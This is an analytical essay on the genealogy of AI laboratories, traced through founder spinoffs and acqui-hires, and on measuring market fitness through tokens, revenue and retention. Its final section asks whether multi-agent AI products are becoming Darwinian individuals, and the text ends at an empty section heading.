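Klepper traced the origins of 714 companies that began making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1925. He classed 142 as spinoffs because at least one founder had worked for another carmaker. Another 224 came from other lines of business, such as carriages or bicycles, and the remaining 348 were startups with neither background. He counted the main founder's previous employer as a spinoff's parent and the other founders' previous employers as secondary parents.

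His main measure of success was the yearly risk that a firm would stop making cars. Outside Detroit, this risk was 34% lower for spinoffs than for startups, and in Detroit it was about 70% lower. Most of the additional advantage in Detroit came from spinoffs of leading carmakers that started with a lot of capital. In any given year, leading carmakers' odds of producing a spinoff were also about 2.8 times those of other firms.

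Klepper's data on chipmakers come closer to showing that traits pass from parent firms to spinoffs. Fairchild Semiconductor pioneered the monolithic integrated circuit, which has all its components on one piece of semiconductor, and most chipmakers in Silicon Valley descended from Fairchild in some way. Of the Silicon Valley firms that began making integrated circuits between 1965 and 1987, 92% started with monolithic ones, compared with 47% of firms elsewhere. Only 13% of the firms that started without them ever switched to them. Nearly all the spinoffs and their parents made monolithic circuits, so Klepper could not use this trait to compare spinoffs from different parents. But he cites a companion study of more specific chip types that found spinoffs were more likely to make the types their parents made.

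Market success did not determine how many spinoffs a firm produced. Texas Instruments consistently had a larger market share than Fairchild, but it was the parent of only three of the 53 spinoffs among the larger chipmakers, compared with 14 for Fairchild.

*Scaling Production* criticizes Klepper's car study, arguing that some of the key firms he counted as spinoffs may not have been spinoffs, and that he should have looked at how many cars firms made as well as how long they survived. On this account, Detroit already led the industry by 1903, and it became the undisputed hub because its firms worked out how to manufacture cars by putting models on the market and learning from the results. Several of them had made progress on this by 1910.

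Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, measured how a founder's departure from one firm to start another affects both the old firm and the new one. He used an annual directory of lawyers to follow 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. He classed 137 of them as progeny, meaning at least one founder had worked at another local firm in the previous three years. He counted a firm as failed if it disappeared from the directory or shrank to a single lawyer.

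When a lawyer left to found a new firm, the parent's failure rate rose about fourfold, and this multiplier then fell by about a tenth each year. The increase was greatest when the two firms did similar work. The parent's failure rate rose about sevenfold if the new firm practised in over half of the parent's areas of law, but only by about 50% if it practised in under a quarter of them, an increase that could be due to chance. Phillips controlled for other departures and found no sign that lawyers were founding firms because their old ones were already failing.

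In their first six years, progeny failed at a rate about 38% below that of firms whose founders had no local experience. But they could also inherit weaknesses, since progeny of failed parents were more than twice as likely to fail as other progeny. Firms founded by a name partner (a senior lawyer after whom a firm is named) resembled their parents most closely in areas of practice and number of junior lawyers per partner.

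This is good evidence that senior people take more of a firm with them than junior people do. However, Phillips compared progeny whose founders had held different ranks, and did not test whether progeny resembled their parents more than unrelated firms of the same age did. He also could not track clients who moved between firms, so some of what looks like inherited skill may be the result of clients following the founder.

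### A short genealogy of AI laboratories

OpenAI has produced several well-known offspring. Other new laboratories descend from Google and Meta:

| Laboratory | Founding | Founders' former employers | Main departure from the parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | A stronger public emphasis on safety |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta | A European company built around open models |
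| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | No product before superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | Tools for customising models |
| AMI Labs | 2026 | Mainly Meta | An alternative to large language models |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | A focus on scientific discovery |

Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. They knew how to train large models and improve them using people's preferences between answers, and Anthropic used both methods in its early assistants. It then added constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The founders could not take GPT-3's weights, OpenAI's private data or its access to computing, so they had to raise money and train models from scratch.

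It is harder to say whether Anthropic's founders took any safety commitments with them from OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead required stronger safeguards when models developed dangerous capabilities. The founders may have brought their concern for safety from OpenAI and devised this procedure later.

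Mistral AI has two clear parents, DeepMind and Meta. Arthur Mensch came from DeepMind, where he had worked on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta, where they had helped build the first Llama model. Mistral followed Meta more than DeepMind, both in the design of its first model, which was Llama's with a few changes, and in publishing the model's weights.

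Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* covers two later descendants of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised "one goal and one product" on its website. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a platform for fine-tuning models. The two companies have very different businesses, and neither began by selling a chatbot to the public.

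New laboratories continued to appear in 2026. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, raised over $1 billion for AMI Labs when it was a month old and had 12 employees, according to DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn*. Many of his colleagues at AMI Labs had worked with him at Meta. AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* relays a *Financial Times* report that Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, and other former senior Google employees founded Discovery Loop with $1.2 billion.

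Some founders are leaving for other industries. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wang was seeking $200 million for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product. *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Kevin Weil was planning an AI science company worth at least $750 million. Klepper's definition would exclude a spinoff in another industry, and Phillips expects his approach to explain less when the new firm is very different from its parent. For example, a drug company might keep OpenAI's research habits but have no use for its rules on releasing chatbots.

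Founders often leave because they disagree with their employer, which complicates the idea of heredity. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit* (Klepper, 2007) attributes the growth of Detroit's car industry to employees who left established carmakers over disagreements and founded their own firms nearby. Such founders can be expected to keep most of their employer's methods but reject the one they quarrelled about. LeCun left Meta to pursue an alternative to large language models, and several of Anthropic's founders have said that they left OpenAI over differences about safety. A laboratory may therefore resemble its parent least in its approach to safety.

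The parent may also be a team within a firm. LeCun's group at Meta had worked for years on models that predict how the physical world changes, so AMI Labs could be continuing research that Meta did not favour.

### How an acqui-hire works

In an acqui-hire, a large company takes over a startup's key staff without buying the startup. The recent AI deals followed roughly the same steps:

1. The buyer agrees to pay the startup for a licence to its technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using the technology and license it to others.
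2. The buyer hires the founders and the researchers it wants most.
3. The startup passes much of the money on to its investors, who might otherwise object to losing the team.
4. The startup appoints new managers and continues with the remaining staff, or finds another buyer.

The companies disclosed few of the terms, so the figures here come mostly from press reports:

| | Inflection, March 2024 | Character.AI, August 2024 | Windsurf, July 2025 |
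|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of the licence | Microsoft | Google | Google |
| Payment | About $650 million, including about $30 million for a waiver of claims over the hiring | About $2.7 billion | About $2.4 billion |
| Staff who moved | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 employees | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 employees | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 of 250 employees |
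| What remained | A company that turned to business customers | The chatbot app and most of the staff | The editor, its brand and most of the staff, which Cognition bought three days later |

Microsoft built a new consumer AI division around Inflection's team. This is fairly close to reproduction, except that the new unit grew inside another firm. Klepper discusses a similar case, National Semiconductor, which already existed in Connecticut when it hired Fairchild's head of manufacturing to rebuild it in Silicon Valley. Klepper followed the usual practice of calling it a Fairchild spinoff, but questioned whether that was right. Although Inflection survived, Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's deal with it as a merger in law and cleared it.

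The Character.AI deal is better described as an offspring returning to its parent. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found the company, and the deal brought them back with some of the people they had hired. The app kept running, and Character.AI planned to rely more on other developers' models.

Windsurf's leaders, including Mohan, and some of its researchers joined Google, while Cognition, the maker of Devin, got its product, a code editor, through an ordinary acquisition. Either company could be considered Windsurf's successor, depending on whether one traces the people or the product.

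These deals are also a test of Hodgson and Knudsen's claim that a routine usually dies with its firm. The people who shared the routines left together, so they could take more with them than a single senior researcher could. A routine could therefore survive the move while the old firm continued without it, which makes a shell's survival weak evidence that it kept its routines. The shell also starts with licence money, whereas nothing in Phillips's study suggests that law firms received comparable payments when their partners left.

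An ordinary takeover can also produce spinoffs. In Klepper's data, the odds that a carmaker's employees would found a new firm were more than twice as high around the time another company bought their employer. A company that buys an AI laboratory to keep its methods to itself may therefore end up spreading them through employees who leave to start their own firms.

### Several parents, imitation and investors

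Animals usually inherit equally from two parents, but a laboratory can have any number of parents and take different amounts from each. Klepper's method assigns Mistral to whichever employer its main founder left, although Mistral's first model owed more to Meta. Mixed parentage may also raise the risk of failure. Among the progeny firms Phillips studied, those with several parents failed at about 2.4 times the rate of those with one, perhaps because their founders had to reconcile different ways of working. However, only 19 firms had several parents, and the result was only marginally significant.

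Staff keep moving between firms after a firm is founded, but Phillips left these later moves out of his study. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks. If he brought a method with him, Anthropic got it from OpenAI, its parent firm, three years after being founded. A family tree based only on founders would not show that transfer.

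Laboratories can also resemble each other without sharing any staff. The Chinese company 01.AI used much the same design as Meta's Llama in its first large model, because Meta had described the design publicly. Discovery Loop's founders came from Google, but like Anthropic it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Practices can also pass from offspring to parent, as happened if OpenAI copied the idea of its safety framework from Anthropic.

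Imitation is probably easier among AI laboratories than among the chipmakers Klepper studied, few of which ever switched to monolithic circuits. A published training method can spread to dozens of laboratories within months. Tacit knowledge, such as when to distrust a good test score, is less likely to spread this way, so descent from a parent laboratory may matter most for practices that are hard for outsiders to observe.

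Laboratories with famous parents can survive more often because investors favor them, even if they inherit nothing useful from those parents. Suppose 60% of laboratories with famous parents get generous funding, compared with 20% of the others. If 80% of well-funded laboratories survive for five years and 30% of the rest do, then 60% of those with famous parents survive, compared with 40% of the others. The 20-point gap comes entirely from funding. Klepper treats a spinoff's starting capital as a sign of its competence, but the capital may partly reflect what investors believed about its parent.

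Investors mostly decide which new laboratories survive their first few years. Singh cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, so customers could not yet select among most of them.

Investors don't require a startup's leader to come from a leading AI company. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* describes Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion while its leader, Ben Spector, was on leave from his doctorate at Stanford. Around the same time, Humans&, staffed by researchers from leading AI companies, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. The difference is consistent with investors paying more for experience, but the two companies also had different plans, and a single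 comparison is weak evidence.

### Measuring heredity in safety practices

A study of heredity in safety would need to know what each founder's former employer did at the time the founder left, rather than what it does today. It would also need each founder's rank, and the practices of unrelated laboratories that started in the same year. Researchers could then score every laboratory on, say, ten practices, such as whether safety staff can block a release, and fit

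y = h x + e.

Here x is how far the founders' former employers scored above the average for established laboratories, weighted by the number of founders from each. y is the new laboratory's score relative to others of its year, and e is the part of y that parentage does not explain. If h is clearly above zero, laboratories tend to inherit safety practices. If h is below zero, founders tend to reject their former employers' practices.

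Suppose two founders come from a laboratory that scores 8 and one from a laboratory that scores 5, when the average is 4. The parents' weighted score is 7, so x is 7 − 4 = 3. If the new laboratory scores 1.5 points above others of its year, that fits an h of 1.5/3 = 0.5, but one laboratory could score that well for many other reasons.

There may be too few laboratories to settle the question soon. Suppose researchers study one practice in 40 new laboratories, 20 of which have parents that followed it. If 14 of those 20 adopt the practice and 8 of the other 20 do, the gap is 30 percentage points. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the researchers would need about 84 laboratories, nearly three times *The Economist*'s count. Many new laboratories also share OpenAI as a parent, so they are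 not independent cases.

Laws in California and New York push large developers towards similar published frameworks, so those documents are poor evidence of a laboratory's ancestry. Arbitrary details would be better evidence, such as an unusual order of sign-offs or an odd threshold that no regulator requires and no customer rewards. If such details recur in the unpublished procedures of a parent and its offspring but not in those of unrelated laboratories, staff probably carried them across. Researchers would need internal documents to make this comparison, and they would still have to check whether anyone follows the procedures.

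## Usage share, token volume and revenue as measures of market fitness

Selection requires inheritance between AI systems and differences in how well they do. Market fitness is a system's expected success in being kept, copied or extended through market choices. Nobody can observe it directly, so analysts measure users, tokens or revenue instead. These measures can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

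Suppose customers send 60% of their tokens to model X, which costs $0.50 per million, and 40% to model Y, which costs $5. For every 100 million tokens, X earns $30 and Y earns $200. X leads the market by token volume but has only 13% of the revenue.

### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it counts | Level it records best | Common distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | People or accounts that used a service in a given period | Product | Free use, bundling |
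| Tokens | Text that a model read and wrote | Checkpoint | Longer reasoning, cached text, discounts |
| Revenue | Money charged to customers | Firm | Subsidies, long contracts, resale |
| Retention | The percentage of new customers still active after a given time | Whichever level the analyst follows | Occasional users who look like lost customers |

Token counts overstate the market share of models that write at length. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. If K3 and a median model split their customers' work equally, K3 would produce 67% of the tokens. Prices per token mislead for the same reason. K3 cost half as much per output token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 29% less for the whole set of tests.

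Agents also inflate token counts by rereading the same text. If a coding agent sends a 50,000-token project to the model at each of 20 steps, the model reads a million tokens, only 50,000 of which are new. Providers can keep the repeated part in a cache and charge less for it, so the agent's token count rises much faster than its bill.

Usage depends on supply as well as demand. After K3's release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. K3's usage at that point partly reflected how many chips Moonshot had.

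Revenue understates the use of products that people get for little or no money. In August 2025, the United States government licensed ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and Google's Gemini for $0.47, according to Costa. Those deals could make all three products available to the entire federal workforce while adding almost nothing to the companies' revenue.

Revenue can also continue after customers stop using a product. If a company signs a one-year, $120,000 contract and its staff stop using the product in March, the supplier still collects the full amount. Bundling similarly inflates user counts, because an office suite that includes an AI assistant gives the assistant users who might never have chosen it separately. Taboga lists bundling and switching costs among the advantages that protect established suppliers even when comparable weights are freely available.

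### Size, growth and influence on later systems

Suppose Y's developer halves the price and customers respond by using twice as many tokens. Y's token share rises from 40% to 57%, but its revenue share stays at 87%. Whether Y has become fitter depends on whether the extra use attracts more developers to Y or only takes up server capacity.

Current size is also a poor guide to growth. If X's token volume grows by 10% a year and Y's by 60%, Y will overtake X during the second year.

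Influence on later systems can differ from both size and growth. If each developer spends half of its revenue on a successor, Y's developer has $100 to spend for every $15 that X's has. But X can still shape later systems if its weights are public or its users' clicks are used in training.

The number of companies that host an open model measures how widely people have copied it, but copying does not guarantee use. In their study of hosted models, Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B received little traffic even though a fair number of hosts offered it.

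### Tokens and dollars on OpenRouter

Much of the public evidence on these measures comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed 380 trillion tokens that passed through the service between January 2024 and April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's monthly token volume.

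In the week of 13 April 2026, open-weight models processed 48.4% of OpenRouter's tokens but accounted for 15.3% of spending. Customers therefore paid, on average, about five times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

Borri and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl index of concentration for models and for developers. Dividing 1 by that index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same concentration:

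| Equivalent number of equal competitors | Start of 2024 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models, by tokens | 9 | 30 |
| Models, by dollars | 10 | 10 |
| Developers, by tokens | 7 | 9 |
| Developers, by dollars | 5 | 3 |

The market fragmented when measured by tokens per model but consolidated when measured by dollars per developer. The starting values are less reliable than the later ones. OpenRouter processed only 11.4 billion tokens in its first recorded week, compared with 15.6 trillion in its last, so a few early customers could have shifted the starting values.

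Share prices were more closely related to the use of closed models than to the use of open-weight models. Borri and colleagues ranked listed companies by how strongly their share prices moved with growth in AI use. The top fifth later earned 0.52 percentage points more per week than the bottom fifth when the ranking used growth in the use of closed models, and 0.23 points more when it used open-weight models. These returns cover only about two years of an AI boom. They also concern listed companies in every industry, so they do not show which laboratories investors choose to fund.

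### Whether customers stay with a model or its developer

On OpenRouter, the ranking of models changes faster than the ranking of developers. In early 2026, an average of 35% of the ten models that customers spent the most on were still in the top ten 12 weeks later, compared with 80% of the ten leading developers. However, ranks can stay stable even if every customer is replaced. A developer also has fewer rivals for a place in the top ten than a model does. The data cover only 90 days, so the 12-week averages are based on very few comparisons.

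Borri and colleagues also tracked individual accounts. Of the accounts that started using models from one of five leading developers, 6% to 13% were still active in the twelfth week, depending on the developer. Anthropic had the highest share, at 12.8%. Of the accounts that started using a particular model, about 5% were still using it. Part of this gap is automatic, because anyone who keeps using a model also keeps using its developer. A better test of loyalty to developers would compare how many customers leave a model for the same developer's next model with how many leave for a rival's.

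*State of AI*, by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that most new users of a model soon left it, but about 40% of those who began using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month.

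The 40% and the 5% conflict less than they seem to. The 40% comes from two of the most loyal groups, while the 5% covers all models. Aubakirova and colleagues also count anyone active during a month, whereas Borri and colleagues count those active in a single week. Someone who uses a model in one week out of ten, at random, would be counted in 10% of weeks but 34% of four-week months.

Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the loyal groups to a "Glass Slipper effect", in which customers who need a certain job done adopt the first model that can do it, build their systems around it, and then have little reason to switch. Another explanation is that people who try a model soon after its release are heavier users to begin with. Distinguishing the two would require comparing early and late users whose habits were similar before they tried the model.

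A model can be heavily used without retaining most of its users. Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the most heavily used models in the study, yet no group of its new users stayed in large numbers. A cheap model can keep its token volume by attracting new users as fast as it loses earlier ones. Lost users can also return, as some of DeepSeek's did months later.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) comes closest to showing where departing customers go. Fradkin used OpenRouter's public figures from 11 January to 11 April 2025 to examine how the release of three models affected the use of others. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama did not visibly change. Customers seemed to be switching to a newer checkpoint in the same model family.

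Use of the two Gemini releases in the study grew quickly without any obvious decline in the use of competing models, which Fradkin interprets as market expansion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was initially free and rate-limited, so its early use may not predict demand once customers had to pay.

OpenRouter's daily volume rose from around 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion during those three months, so a model whose use stayed constant would have lost about four fifths of its share.

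Revenue grew much more slowly than token volume, from about $85,000 a day to over $200,000. Fradkin calculated revenue at April 2025 prices throughout, so the difference must come from a shift in use towards cheaper tokens, not from price cuts.

### How common multi-homing is

Multi-homing is the use of several competing models or suppliers by one customer or application. Fradkin calls it common and found it in all four applications he examined (the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, and the character-chat applications SillyTavern and Shapes Inc). Borri and colleagues, with data on far more applications, found that only 35.8% used two or more models in April 2026, down from 38.3% in 2025, so the median application sent all its tokens to a single model.

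Both findings can be true because Fradkin chose popular applications, whereas Borri and colleagues weighted every application equally. Suppose 64 small applications each use one model and process a million tokens a month, while 36 large ones each use several models and process 100 million. Only 36% of the applications multi-home, but they process 98% of the tokens, so they matter most to someone selling a model.

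A popular application can also multi-home, or use more than one model, even if none of its customers do. For example, half of a coding tool's users might always choose Claude and the other half always choose Gemini. Fradkin's totals for each application could be the same if every user alternated between the two.

Individual accounts look more varied. Borri and colleagues report that 70% of OpenRouter accounts used at least two providers and that the average account used more than five models. But these figures cover the whole period, so an account that used one model for a year and then switched permanently to another provider's model counts as having used two providers. The 35.8% figure covers one month and comes closer to measuring simultaneous use, although it includes applications whose models all come from one developer.

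None of these studies shows how long people stay with an application. OpenRouter records the requests an application sends but not which of its customers renew, so it cannot provide the product half of a swap test. Its data also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, and Fradkin found no public data from Cursor. Much of the usage that OpenRouter does record comes from programmers and people who chat with fictional characters.

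### Why companies change suppliers less often

Businesses appear to be much more loyal than OpenRouter's users. Costa reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from an existing provider. Both figures come from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor that surveyed 150 technical leaders in July 2025 and about 500 decision-makers that November.

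Costa also reports that 81% of very large companies used three or more model families, up from 68% in 2025. The 81% figure comes from a January 2026 survey of 100 executives by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and includes models that companies were only testing. Its margin of error is about eight percentage points.

Menlo, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models in 2025 and OpenAI 27%. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, found OpenAI's models in production at 78% of the companies it surveyed and Anthropic's at 44%. These results are compatible because Menlo estimated spending and Andreessen Horowitz counted companies. Costa cites an independent panel of about 1,000 companies, in which OpenAI's adoption was near 85% and Anthropic's near 55%. The panel supports OpenAI's lead in adoption but does not show which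 company received more money.

Market shares can change greatly even if few companies switch suppliers. In Menlo's surveys, OpenAI's share of spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. If a bank that spends $1 million a year with one supplier keeps that contract and spends another $3 million with a second, the first supplier's share of the bank's spending falls from 100% to 25%. Counting lost customers would miss most of the competition between the two suppliers.

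Companies also stay with a supplier for reasons that have little to do with quality. According to Costa, each additional laboratory requires its own security review and data-processing agreement. A company may therefore renew with an adequate supplier because nobody has time to approve a better one, so enterprise renewals overstate how satisfied customers are. OpenRouter removes much of that work, and its users can leave a supplier after a morning of testing. Retention there probably understates how long most customers stay.

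Both kinds of evidence indicate that customers change models more readily than they change suppliers. Some must change models because developers retire old checkpoints, and part of Menlo's 66% may be companies whose previous model was about to be retired. But a forced upgrade is also a chance to change suppliers, and most companies in the survey stayed with theirs.

### Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

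On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published detailed accounts as part of its application to list its shares. The figures are the company's own, but it submitted them to a regulator. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for the first half of 2025.

Even these accounts allow several estimates of Anthropic's annual revenue. Revenue was about $19.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026. Multiplying second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion by four gives about $46 billion. If revenue grew at a constant rate throughout the first half, it had reached about $70 billion a year by the end of June. Companies often quote this kind of current rate, called run-rate revenue. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* notes that Anthropic left the space for its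 own run-rate figure blank.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. The company filed for a stock market listing in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, but the filing was confidential and did not make its accounts public. On 29 September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The Business Times had reported a figure above $40 billion in mid-August. That would be an extraordinary rise in under seven weeks, so the two reports may have counted different things. Neither figure can be compared directly with Anthropic's revenue over a completed period.

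Accounting rules can widen the gap. Costa notes that Anthropic records sales through cloud companies at their full price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue. A developer that counted only the money it received would report $80 for the same sale.

The companies also count customers differently. OpenAI announced more than a million business customers in late 2025 and stated that 92% of Fortune 500 companies "touch" ChatGPT. Anthropic reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over the year to September 2026. A company could count as touching ChatGPT if only a few employees use it, so the two percentages are weak evidence of which supplier large companies prefer.

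Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, so it can be high even if most of them have left. If ten customers each paid $1 last year, nine have left and the tenth now pays $90, net revenue retention is 900%. Anthropic is unlikely to have lost customers at that rate, since the number paying at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900, but the 900% figure doesn't show how many stayed.

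Anthropic attributes its growth to demand for its models, wider adoption by companies, and products such as Claude Code. That explanation covers several levels of selection, and total revenue does not show how much each contributed.

Investors have also provided far more money than customers have. Anthropic had about $21 billion in revenue from 2023 to June 2026 and had raised $141.1 billion in capital. Its operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only $0.7 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion is a misleading measure of how the business was doing, because $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash charge that reflected the company's rising valuation. Customers' spending probably influenced how much investors would provide, but the firm's ability to train successor models depended heavily on investors' expectations.

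### Choosing a measure for each level

Monthly users and revenue are too coarse to measure the fitness of a single conversation. Retries, abandoned tasks and user ratings reflect users' choices more directly, although users tend to rate flattering responses higher.

Token volume is a good measure of a checkpoint's fitness if the records identify the exact version and analysts adjust for reasoning length and cached text. The number of tasks completed would be better, because it would not rise when a model uses more tokens for the same task. But when a product chooses the model for its users, even a perfect count measures the product maker's decision. For model families, the most useful figure is the percentage of customers leaving a model who move to its successor instead of a rival.

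Measuring a product's market fitness requires retention figures for paying customers, preferably from before and after the product changes models. Makers of coding tools and chatbots almost certainly have these figures, but they have little reason to publish them. Customers' loyalty to applications is therefore the hardest part of this market to observe, even though it is the most direct evidence of whether products can outlast their models.

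Revenue and its growth are the best available measures of customer support for a firm, once analysts have adjusted for resale and long contracts. New capital is a useful addition because it reflects what investors expect. Neither measure accounts for people who build on a firm's published weights or copy its methods, and through them a laboratory with modest sales can still have a large influence on what other laboratories build next.

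## Whether multi-agent products are becoming Darwinian individuals

A Darwinian individual is a member of a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their features, so that selection can act on them. Market success alone does not make a product a Darwinian individual, because a product can gain customers for years without giving rise to new products. Multi-agent products are an interesting candidate because they combine parts that developers can also copy and sell separately. If these products evolve as wholes, selection could change how their agents behave together while every model in them stays the same.

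Biologists disagree about what an individual is. Clarke (2013) counts at least fifteen candidate definitions, based on criteria such as reproduction, immune response and spatial boundaries. The Darwinian definition is narrower. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) applies essentially Lewontin's three conditions to genes, organisms, groups, artefacts and ideas.

### The argument in five premises

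The case for products goes like this:

1. Multi-agent products vary in their prompts, models, tools and division of work.
2. Customers keep or drop each product as a whole.
3. Later products inherit features from earlier ones.
4. Differences between products explain commercial success better than differences between their components do.
5. The components increasingly succeed only through the product.

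If all five hold, the argument concludes, multi-agent products are becoming Darwinian individuals.

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar claim, comparing the formation of these products to symbiogenesis, the merger of separate organisms into one. On its account, language models, code interpreters, search, memory and tools fused into composite systems in 2024 and 2025. By early 2026, these systems had begun to change the conditions later versions would face. Claude Code, for example, changes the codebases it later works in.

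Multi-agent products do vary, as the first premise requires. Claude's Research feature has a separate agent for citations, while Kimi's swarm has an orchestrator that Moonshot trained for the role. But members of a population also have to be distinct enough to be counted separately, and *Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat 2024) lists discreteness as a Darwinian property alongside reproduction and heredity. Two products that run on the same model and import each other's settings are less discrete than two organisms such as bees.

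The second premise holds for most renewals, because the customer gets one answer and one bill. It is weaker where a product offers a choice of models or lets users define their own subagents, because customers can then drop one part and keep the rest.

"Inherit" in the third premise covers two events. A new version inherits from the old one, and a rival's copy inherits from the original, but only the copy adds a product to the population. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point about metamorphosis, in which one animal turns into one other. If no member of a population can leave more than one successor, some can do better than others only while the population shrinks. For example, if four of ten products close and the others each turn into a new version, six remain. Selection eventually has nothing left to act on unless somebody starts new products.

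The argument therefore also needs the premise that products multiply. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) sets the same condition for people and AI systems, arguing that they could together become a new evolutionary individual only if the composite itself reproduced with heredity. The comparison with symbiogenesis leaves out this condition. Cells pass on their mitochondria when they divide, but a search tool that works well with a model need not be paired with it in any later product.

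There is little evidence for the fourth premise, since benchmarks give conflicting results on how much the software around a model matters and public retention figures are lacking. Biologists generally think that a new kind of individual arises when selection on a collection becomes stronger than selection on its units, according to *Extending a Phylogeny-based Method for Detecting Signatures of Multi-level Selection* (2025). But most methods for detecting this require researchers to decide in advance what counts as an individual before and after the change. In AI, an analyst who counts only products as individuals could find selection among products and miss stronger selection among models. The paper's own method uses family trees and genetic sequences, for which version histories and source code would be the nearest substitutes.

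### Three measures, and copying by outside machinery

The fifth premise is about how the success of the parts depends on the success of the whole. Godfrey-Smith uses the term "collective reproducer" for something that reproduces and is made of parts that can also reproduce, such as an animal, whose cells divide. He scores collective reproducers 0, ½ or 1 on three features.

The first is a bottleneck, a narrow stage between generations. Animals pass through a single cell, so growth starts again from the beginning and a small mutation in that cell can affect the whole body. The second is reproductive specialization, which means only some parts can give rise to a new whole, as eggs and sperm do in people and the queen and drones do in a honeybee colony. The third is integration, or how much the parts divide the work and depend on one another. People score high on all three. An oak also starts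 from a single cell but has much less reproductive specialization, and a buffalo herd has little of any of the three.

Godfrey-Smith calls viruses and genes scaffolded reproducers because outside machinery copies them. A cell, for example, copies a virus's genetic material and makes its protein coat. (The term is unrelated to the software scaffold around a model, called the harness below.) Weights files, prompts and code are also scaffolded reproducers in normal use, since engineers and servers copy them.

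Godfrey-Smith designed the three measures for collective reproducers and doubts that they help with scaffolded reproducers. A multi-agent product has no parts that reproduce with their own machinery, so grading it uses the measures beyond their intended purpose. The rough grades below are more useful for comparing the candidates than for deciding whether any of them is a Darwinian individual.

| Candidate | Narrow stage | Reproductive specialization | Integration |
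|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1: copies and most retrained descendants start from one weights file | ½: the developer's stored file is the only source of successors to a closed model, but any copy of an open one can have descendants | 1: the layers work only together |
| Multi-agent product | ½: a repository condenses the code and prompts, but the models often come from elsewhere | ½: code and prompts pass to new products and live sessions mostly do not, while the models have descendants of their own | ½: the agents divide the work, but engineers can often replace one of them |
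| Firm | ½: a spinoff starts with a few founders, who bring some of the parent's routines | 0: almost any employee may leave and found a company | 1: routines depend on one another and usually die with the firm |

The checkpoint scores highest, but partly just because its layers don't normally reproduce separately, so nothing was needed to stop them competing with each other. In this respect it is more like a virus than an animal. The firm's top grade for integration follows Hodgson and Knudsen's view of routines, and would be lower for a laboratory that had turned most of its routines into code. The product's grades are averages over very different cases. A team that ships with open weights in a single repository deserves a 1 for its narrow stage, while a service that rents models from five suppliers is closer to 0.

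### A copied repository and a new version

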